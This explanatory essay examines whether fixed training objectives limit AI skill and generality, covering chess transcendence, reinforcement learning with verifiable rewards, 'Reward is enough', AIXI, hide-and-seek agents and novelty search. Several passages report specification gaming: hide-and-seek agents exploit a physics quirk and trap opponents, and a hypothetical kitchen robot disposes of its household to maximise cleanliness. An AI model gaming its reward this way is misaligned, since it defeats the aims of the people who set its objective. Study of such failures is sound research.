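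Yudkowsky argues that the training objective keeps rewarding GPTs for improving beyond the level of the people who wrote the text, though he did not think that GPTs could factorise large numbers.

Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* challenged its wider claims. One objected that the title describes what the trained model is, while the argument concerns only the task it was trained on. Yudkowsky had written that this task is harder than being an actual human. Critics answered that being human has no fixed level of difficulty either, since a more intelligent person does better at most of what people try to do. Yudkowsky confirmed another reader's narrower interpretation, that prediction leaves room for improvement above human ability, as do practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi. This narrower claim is enough to show that the training objective does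 not itself hold a system to human level.

A model trained to predict human examples may gain abilities that help it predict but never appear in its output. An ideal predictor continuing a beginner's chess game, for example, should produce a beginner's moves, including the blunders, even if it could have identified better ones. Performing above the level of the people it learned from requires some way of choosing outputs other than copying them in proportion to how often they occur in the examples.

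### Outplaying the players who supplied the games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether training on human examples holds a system to human level. They first proved a case in which it does. Suppose several experts face the same positions and each supplies an equal share of the examples. A model that learns the examples perfectly, and plays each move as often as the experts do, earns the average of the experts' scores. An average cannot exceed the highest score in it, so the model cannot beat the best expert.

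The proof assumes that the model copies the experts' proportions, but language models have a setting called *temperature* that can change those proportions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in proportion to its probabilities. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. In some position, 40% of players might move the rook, with the other 60% split among less common mistakes. A model at temperature 1 would then move the rook 40% of the time, while a model near zero would do so nearly every time.

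This amounts to a vote among the players in the training data, and a vote can be more accurate than any of the voters. Suppose five players choose between a good move and a bad one, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.68

With 25 such players, the figure rises to about 85%. The players may also be good at different things. If one is strong in openings and another in endgames, a model that follows whoever is reliable in each phase can beat both.

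Zhang's team trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models saw only the written moves and results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The team trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at around 1500, well above any player in their training data. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that low-temperature sampling acts like a majority vote among the players and removes their occasional blunders.

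The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to its examples being too alike. In common positions, the stronger players' moves varied less, so the errors they did make were more often the same. If all five voters in the example always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than one player. If their errors are independent but each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

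A rating of 1500 is far below mastery, but it refutes the claim that imitation limits a model to the skill of the people it imitates. A model with a fixed objective of predicting human moves outplayed every human who supplied them. The mechanism is limited, however, because a move can win the vote only if enough voters already favour it. Voting would never have selected AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. Zhang's team makes the same point, describing the effect as "just denoising of errors" and not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

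### Rewards for answers a machine can check

Developers now also use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards a model for correct answers. Training starts with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, gives each attempt a reward. A mathematics verifier compares the final answer with the known one, and a programming verifier runs the program through tests. The objective is the average reward over the training problems, and it does not depend on whether the model's solutions resemble human ones.

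A common version, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and compares the results:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

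Random moves are enough to start a program learning Go by self-play, but random tokens almost never form a solution to a mathematics problem. A language model therefore needs human text to find its first correct answers, and the habits its base model learned from that text still affect what it tries. It may never find solutions that are too unlike the text.

### New abilities or better odds?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether such training lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve. Their measure was *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it succeeds on a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

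1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the model will probably fail on a single attempt, but over 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A high k can therefore reveal abilities that an ordinary test misses. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics problems that were not in its training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
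|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. Yue's team found the same pattern in several model families and on programming and visual problems. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved only 19 of those 23 and no others. For most of the hardest problems the base model solved, the researchers found at least one solution with valid reasoning, so luck does not explain these successes.

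Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current training of this kind can achieve, but their results contain some exceptions. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model missed. On an easier set of 500 mathematics problems, models trained with each of the six methods they compared scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4 to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more training could take a model past its base.

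Liu and colleagues studied that question in 2025 with prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) cites their work as a leading case for the view that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), the argument depends on training that is varied as well as long.

Training for longer can by itself do harm. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), continuing from the 5th pass through the training problems to the 20th raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, early in its training. The model's pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers interpret this as discovery followed by refinement.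 One run cannot show that discovery always ends, but the early rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only refines what a model can already do.

Other experiments tested refinement directly. *Sharpening* means making a model's likely answers more likely, without checking whether they are right. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared it with training on correctness in three small models, and found that sharpening brought limited gains while rewards for correct answers could bring much larger ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that combined a base model with its trained version. The combination used the base model's tokens except where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time, when it used the trained model's choice. This recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. The base model could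 evidently do most of the reasoning but went wrong at a few decisive points, and sharpening its preferences did not reliably correct these errors.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 38,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts, and the problem will be counted as beyond its ability. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, the model will solve the long problem 90% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but for practical purposes the trained model can do something new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and reports experiments in which training on simple subtasks let models construct complex solutions that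 the base model had lacked.

The type of reward also matters, because a model that gets credit only for a correct final answer learns nothing until it happens to produce one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that if rewards are correct and frequent enough to credit partial progress, training can teach behaviour that the base model had almost no chance of producing. This suggests the limit Yue's team measured comes largely from how current methods explore and give credit, rather than from having a fixed objective.

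Even if the base model set a firm bound, that bound would not be a human one. A base model learns from the writing of far more people than anyone could read, and its bound includes whatever it can solve in hundreds of attempts. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions can also raise the bound. Yue and colleagues found that it increased a small model's success rate at every number of attempts they tested. The examples also need not come from people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that data that systems generate through their own interactions may make up for a shortage of human text.

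The AI results of 2026 that they list include a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians had not proved this, so a model had no human proof to copy. The originality claim depends partly on whether such systems can also go beyond the concepts in human writing, an obstacle sometimes called the abstraction barrier. But the skill claim fails for systems that learn from human examples as well as for those that learn from the rules of a game.

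## Can a single objective produce general abilities?

A machine that beats everyone at chess may be unable to do anything else. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it learned each game separately. Its victories refute the claim that a fixed objective limits a machine's skill, but not the claim that such an objective keeps a machine narrow.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that one simple reward could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, even if nobody rewards those abilities directly. In a rich enough environment, an *agent* (a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them) would acquire them as subgoals because it could not earn much reward without them.

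The first example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To keep eating, it has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them.

Suppose a squirrel buries 100 nuts among 10,000 possible spots, and each dig uses a twentieth of the energy in a nut. If it digs at random, it needs about 100 digs to find each nut, which use as much energy as five nuts contain. If it remembers the spots, it needs only one dig per nut. The squirrel's only reward is food, but it starves without memory. If nuts lay all over the ground, memory would make no difference.

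Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, which a person judges by inspecting the kitchen now and then. The robot would need to recognise and handle dirty dishes, follow conversations for signs of future mess, and encourage young children to be tidier. Another agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may therefore matter little, because very different goals require many of the same abilities in a complex world.

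The hypothesis is that abilities arise without being rewarded directly. Producing an ability by rewarding it, for example by giving a point for every correctly named object, would be trivial. The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that a high-scoring strategy requires these abilities, which the squirrel example makes plausible. The second is that a learning system will find such a strategy. Silver and colleagues conjecture that it will but offer no guarantee, and they accept that people can construct environments in which learning fails.

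### An average over every environment

General ability has an exact definition, though not a practical one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a sum over all environments μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ), the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

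The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. This builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test gives the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 for k = 5, but people reasonably prefer the simpler rule.

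Specialised agents score poorly on this measure. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in a 30-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻³⁰, about one billionth. Another that earns only 0.01 in a 10-bit environment scores about 10,000 times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue very low, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has tended to bring reward after each observation, since that learner earns some reward in a great many environments.

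AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives each the initial weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It explores if what it learns is likely to bring more reward later.

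Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across the weighted environments, though another agent may beat it in a particular one. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to $10 notes one at a time and hands over each one if the player says "Yes". At the 13th note, a player who says "Yes" is shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live, whereas an intelligent player has every reason to say "Yes" again.

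Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in every case. Finding the shortest program that specifies an environment would require running all the shorter programs to see what they produce. Some would run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which, so a program that is still running can't always be ruled out. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would take far too long. Some computable approximations improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily.

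AIXI always maximises whatever reward it receives. Legg and Hutter admit that "in a sense its goal is fixed", but add that this hardly limits the agent, because they have not specified what causes the reward. The reward may come from winning a game in one environment and from solving a puzzle in another, and the agent has to find out which.

The theorem therefore shows that a fixed rule is compatible with the greatest possible generality, but not that a narrow goal makes a machine general. For example, an agent whose only environment is a chessboard gets no extra reward for being able to cook. Silver and colleagues need a different result, that one reward in one complex environment is enough to produce general abilities, and only experiments can show whether it is.

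### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes an early experiment of this kind, a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers moved among walls, boxes and two ramps. Players could move, grab an object or lock it in place. At each step the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. Players were also penalised for straying too far from the play area, but there were no other rewards or penalties, so they received no direct reward for touching a box.

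At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to make forts by pushing boxes together and locking them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the forts and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything.

The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had discovered a quirk of the simulation. The program let players push themselves along even when they were not on the ground, so a seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

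The reward stayed the same throughout these six stages. Each team was part of the other's environment, so a new strategy from one team gave the other a new problem. Self-play in Go works the same way, but here the competition also taught the players to use tools and divide up work. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The hide-and-seek players learned a series of skills from one reward, but those skills were closely tied to the game. The researchers gave the trained players five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with beginners and with players that had learned by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek players did slightly better than both groups on three tasks, including one that involved locking a box and returning to the starting point. On a task that required building a shelter around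 a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the beginners, even though they had practised building forts. Players from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones on tasks that involved moving objects.

### Language models

Language models are a more recent and much stronger case. Silver and colleagues noted that, by 2021, the single objective of predicting text had advanced work on grammar, summarising and dialogue, which researchers had often treated as separate problems. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI systems can do in 2026. These systems have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and drafted patches for them, and compared hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

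Training a model to predict text produces broad abilities because text is so varied. A model trained on sums, translations, legal arguments and computer programs can lower its average loss by getting better at predicting any of them. Genewein and colleagues connect this with AIXI, because a sufficiently good predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. On this view, training a large model on varied text is a limited, practical approximation to weighing every computable hypothesis. They call the argument incomplete and note that current models are still weak at continual learning, tasks with very long inputs and robust planning.

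Silver and colleagues doubted that prediction would be enough by itself, because it provides no principle for choosing actions and a system that imitates people may be limited to what they already do. Developers have since added rewards for correct answers and for responses that people prefer, so the latest models do not show what prediction alone can achieve. They can still be used to test the claim that fixed objectives limit generality, because at each stage of training the developers used a score that the model could not alter. The models are capable at many kinds of task, so a defender of the claim would now have to argue that they lack some further kind of generality.

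### Circularity, candidates and shortcuts

*Reward is enough* drew several replies. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called the paper's argument circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by reward maximisation. He compared this with explaining wealth by the goal of accumulating money, when being wealthy just means having accumulated a lot of it.

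This criticism is fair for the broadest wording, under which almost any clever behaviour would count as confirmation, but specific versions are not circular. Tool use can be defined without reference to reward, so it was an open question whether players rewarded only for hiding or seeking would learn it. When the researchers simplified the environment, some players did not learn to use tools.

Roitblat also argued that reward can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns or that a search tree is a good way to compare moves, because its designers had built this in.

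Reward does need something to select from, but the candidates can be much simpler than the result. The hide-and-seek players could only move, grab and lock objects, and they learned through trial and error to combine these actions to build forts. The designers' choices still mattered a great deal. In training, the researchers used a second network to estimate future rewards, and let it see the whole play area. When they restricted it to what the player could see, the players never got past using ramps in the time available. Training on much smaller batches of experience failed altogether.

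*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) objects that the kitchen robot need not acquire the abilities on the list. It could maximise cleanliness permanently by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A person has to impose constraints from outside to prevent this, and a more capable robot needs more of them.

Something similar happened in a variant of hide-and-seek where seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the still-frozen seekers into a corner and boxed them in. A reward therefore does not guarantee the abilities its designers have in mind, because another strategy may earn as much or more. This makes the abilities hard to predict, but it doesn't make the agent less capable. The hiders had to cooperate to trap the seekers, and a robot that disposed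 of a household would also need considerable abilities.

Glukhov adds an example from data transmission. One way to protect a message from errors is to send it several times, and an optimiser could find the best number of repetitions. A block code is much more efficient, since it adds only a short summary to each block of data, which the receiver can use to repair some errors. He thinks no such optimisation could produce block codes. That is true of a search that varies only the number of repetitions, because changing that number never produces such a code. A search over computer programs, such as AlphaEvolve's, includes block codes among its candidates, although finding one may be very hard.

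### Can one number represent every goal?

People and animals want many things at once, and these often conflict. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that intelligence involves weighing such aims against each other, and that a single number is poorly suited to this. *Reward is enough* had suggested combining aims in a weighted sum, as Samuel's program did with the features of a checkerboard.

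A system that maximises a weighted sum of goals can miss good compromises. Suppose a kitchen robot has three strategies, each scored for cleanliness and quiet. The first scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. With weight w on cleanliness and 1 − w on quiet, the third strategy's weighted sum is always 4. The first strategy's is 10w and the second's is 10(1 − w), and the larger of these is always at least 5. The robot will therefore never choose the third strategy, whatever the weights, though many households would prefer it.

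A different single number does select the third strategy. If the robot's score is the lower of its two results, that strategy scores 4 and the others score 0. The weakness is therefore in the weighted sum, not in using a single number. Keeping separate scores still has a practical advantage, as Vamplew and colleagues point out. An agent that does so can prepare for several possible priorities and switch when its users' priorities change, while an agent trained on one fixed weighting may have to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues also consider that an agent with a single reward might develop its own internal way of balancing aims, but they think building one in is more practical.

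Their other main concern is safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a powerful machine that harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. This is a reason not to build such an agent, but it is no reason to think the agent would be incapable. They accept that maximising one number without restriction may produce complex, intelligent behaviour.

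A *Markov reward* depends at each step only on the agent's current situation and action, not on how the agent got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such rewards can express many but not all tasks of each of three types: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of the sequences of events that result. They also gave efficient procedures for finding a suitable reward or establishing that none exists.

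*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives "always go in the same direction" as an example of a task that a Markov reward cannot express. Suppose a reward makes "always north" and "always south" both optimal. Then north and south are each a best action at every point, so an agent that alternates between them is also optimal, although it fails the task. A Markov reward also cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal behaviour. If the mixture is optimal, each of the three moves must be as good as the others, so always playing rock is optimal too.

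Both examples depend on how people describe the situation. If the description includes the agent's previous move, a reward for repeating that move expresses the first task. In the second, an opponent who learns from past rounds will exploit any predictable pattern, so random play is worthwhile under the ordinary reward for winning.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) discusses another counterexample, in which two strategies differ only in a situation that neither ever reaches. They always receive the same reward, so no Markov reward can rank one above the other. This hardly seems to limit what a machine can achieve, because both strategies produce exactly the same results.

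All these results concern which goals a reward can express. *Reward is enough* points out that its hypothesis is about the abilities an agent gains by pursuing a goal that a reward does express. An agent could learn language and planning from a reward for collecting pebbles even if no Markov reward could express "always go in the same direction".

### Can a narrow goal become a broad one?

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), the philosopher Karim Jebari and his co-author Joakim Lundborg offer a different reason to expect narrow machines to stay narrow. They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent needs both beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. They apply the words "belief" and "desire" to anything whose behaviour those words help to predict, without assuming that it feels anything.

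A desire is *productive*, in their terms, to the extent that it can guide behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to reach a winning position on a digital board is not productive. If AlphaZero instead wanted to win chess matches in general, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play.

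Jebari and Lundborg argue that observing the world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires. New desires have to come from desires the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. A narrow desire can produce only narrower ones, so the desire to win at chess can lead to the desire to move a particular pawn, but not the desire to make paperclips. They conclude that a specialised agent cannot become a general one merely by improving itself, however good it gets at its speciality.

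*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* asks where an agent's first desire comes from, if every desire needs an earlier one. It answers that training can create desires by changing the system. For example, a network gains a desire to win the computer game StarCraft by being trained to play it. If "the agent" means the network alone, the training procedure is an outside influence, which Jebari and Lundborg allow. If it means the network together with the training procedure, then an agent without general aims can acquire them through its own workings. Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion therefore depends heavily on which definition is used.

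The reply also objects to calling AlphaZero superintelligent with respect to its own narrow goal, because by that standard a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result because it counts success at goals in general.

A modest version of the argument is correct. A finished AlphaZero whose observations and actions are confined to a board will not begin to run a factory, however much it improves at chess. But Jebari and Lundborg count the desire to maximise the number of paperclips as highly productive, since almost anything in the world might help or hinder it. That goal is single, simple and fixed, so their distinction between narrow and broad goals differs from the distinction between fixed and changeable ones.

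A system does not need broad desires to have broad abilities. A language model can switch between very different tasks at a user's request, whether or not it wants anything. Jebari and Lundborg distinguish intelligence from general agency, and their argument is about general agency.

### What the environment contributes

The same reward can produce one skill or many, so general ability must depend in large part on the environment. Baker and colleagues tested this by simplifying the hide-and-seek environment while keeping the reward the same.

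| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Even one-on-one games went through all six stages when walls were placed randomly. Without walls, larger teams reached only four stages and one-on-one games only two. In some of the simplest versions, the hiders never built forts and instead ran away, using boxes as movable shields.

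Silver and colleagues expect some kind of intelligence to emerge in any rich environment, much as children develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. In hide-and-seek, removing only the walls eliminated a third of the stages, although the game is far simpler than the natural world, so this result cannot refute their claim.

A complex environment does not help produce general abilities unless the reward depends on that complexity. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment in which the agent receives the maximum reward whatever it does. Doing nothing is then as good as any other strategy, so the agent has no reason to understand its surroundings. A squirrel, by contrast, needs its memory because food is scattered and hidden and digging takes effort.

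An agent may also fail to learn a behaviour that would earn it more reward. In another variant of hide-and-seek, the hiders received extra reward for eating food, which they could do only while out of sight. The food kept reappearing at different places within a central square. When the sides of this square were a sixth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after about 15 billion steps of experience. When the sides were a fifth as long, they needed about 45 billion steps. When the sides were a quarter as long, they built a small fort for themselves and ignored the food, even though eating it would still have earned them extra reward.

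## When does optimising for an objective stop improving performance?

Optimisers often stop short of the best score their objective allows, as the hiders did when they ignored the food. The cause can be either the search or the score that guides it.

An optimiser can choose only among the candidates it reaches, and in most problems it reaches a tiny fraction of them. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, divides the shortfall accordingly. Let R be the highest score of any strategy that the optimiser could reach with its method and budget. Then

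J\* − J(s) = (R − J(s)) + (J\* − R)

R − J(s) is the improvement the optimiser missed among the strategies it could reach. J\* − R is the shortfall from being unable to reach the best strategy. Searching the same region more thoroughly reduces only R − J(s), because a search that cannot leave a region will not find anything outside it, however much computation it uses.

In Shu's experiments, programs searched for the lowest of 101 points on a bumpy line. A program that accepted only small local improvements found the lowest point in 20.5% of its runs. One that crossed into another region whenever it got stuck found it in 92.6%. Both had the same fixed objective and the same budget of 45 steps. With so few points, an unguided jump wastes few steps. In a large space, most jumps land somewhere useless, so the search needs guidance on where to look.

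### Dead ends

An optimiser often has only its score to guide it, and changes that raise the score can lead away from the solution. Researchers call such problems *deceptive*. One example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together. An optimiser that scored each move by how far apart it brought the fingers would keep pulling.

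*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes a well-known experiment on deception. A simulated robot had a fixed time to get through a maze. A small neural network steered it, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program tested many networks, let the highest scorers reproduce with random changes, and repeated this for up to 250,000 tests. In the ordinary version, a network scored higher the closer its robot was to the goal when time ran out. The mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. In the harder maze, networks had to pass through much lower scores before any could reach the goal.

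*Novelty search* replaces closeness to the goal with a score for ending up somewhere new:

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots. These are drawn from the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual in their time. In the maze, dist is the squared straight-line distance. A robot that stops in a dead end where many others have stopped scores almost nothing. The first to get round the next corner scores highly, even if that takes it away from the goal.

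| Score used for selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random numbers | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selection by closeness to the goal did no better than random selection. In the medium maze it worked every time, but took about three times as many tests as novelty search. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for selection by distance, and their best walkers covered 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. A robot that falls forwards covers some ground straight away, so selection by distance can favour lunging over clumsy first attempts at walking.

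These results count against a particular score. The goal was to reach a point in the maze, and straight-line distance was a poor measure of progress because it ignored the walls. Scoring by distance along the corridors would not have led to dead ends, but the designers would have needed to know the route already to calculate it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) makes the general point that writing a good score for a hard problem is much like knowing the intermediate steps in advance.

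### Novelty is an objective too

Novelty search is an optimiser with a fixed objective. Lehman and Stanley wrote the novelty formula before the search began and did not change it, and they say that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty". The score for stopping in a given corner falls as more robots stop there, but the rule that produces the score stays the same. The maze experiment therefore compares one fixed objective with another. The program also had to check every robot against the original goal to determine when to end the search.

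Choosing this objective takes some knowledge of the problem, because somebody has to decide which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Robots equally far from the goal on opposite sides then counted as identical, so reaching a dead end could make a promising position elsewhere no longer count as new. The amount of detail mattered much less. With the maze divided into 16 squares, the search still worked but took about three times as long. Recording the robot's position 200 times along its path made no significant difference.

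Novelty search also needs a space small enough to explore. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal solved it in 2. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested novelty search in a series of enclosed mazes, where it succeeded 48 times in the hard maze, 39 times in a harder one and 24 times in the hardest. In Go, a program could produce new games forever by placing stones at random, but hardly any would help it learn to win.

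*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) found a way to get variety from the original objective without rewarding robots for being different. It divides a maze into squares and keeps a separate score for the reward that a robot earns in each. These scores add up to the original one. Lexicase selection then considers them one at a time in random order, so a robot that excels in one square can reproduce even if its total is poor. With 16 or 64 squares, this beat MAP-Elites, a popular method that deliberately keeps a varied collection of solutions.

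Lehman and Stanley recommend using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an ordinary objective to refine it. They do not claim that novelty search is better in general than optimising for an objective.

### Can greatness be planned?

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that searching for a fixed objective "may ultimately limit what can be achieved". They reason that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score shows about which direction to search. For example, a program that is one bug away from working can be scored on how many tests it passes, but a random string of characters scores zero, as do nearly all strings similar to it.

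*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) extends this argument to science and invention, where the steps towards a great achievement rarely resemble it. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but nobody invented the vacuum tube to build a computer. A nineteenth-century committee that funded only work resembling a computer would have rejected work on vacuum tubes. In *Case Study 2*, the book's chapter on AI, Stanley and Lehman argue that their own field makes this mistake. They say its researchers judge ideas by whether they seem to bring human-level AI closer, and its journals favour papers that improve performance or prove theoretical guarantees.

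The argument is strong against judging every step by its resemblance to the goal, but weaker against having a goal at all. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes also had an objective, which was to improve radio and telephone equipment. The example shows the value of many people pursuing different aims, and of someone noticing that a result from one field is useful in another. A system with one final goal can do some of this by exploring for the sake of that goal. AlphaGo Zero's search, for instance, gave a bonus to moves it had rarely tried, to help it find winning ones.

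### Two networks that draw the same skull

Much of the inspiration for the book came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 as parents of the next 15. Most possible pictures are shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting ones by following whatever caught their eye. These included a butterfly and a skull whose ancestors did not look like skulls. When researchers tried to evolve such pictures automatically by scoring each candidate on its resemblance to the target, the results were still poor after 30,000 generations.

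Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, however, can reproduce the skull almost perfectly by adjusting all of a network's weights in small steps that reduce the error. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network trained this way represents the skull as well as the Picbreeder network does.

Each Picbreeder picture comes from a small neural network that takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output at every point, and researchers can draw a similar map of what each neuron contributes. Kumar's team rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a copy, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

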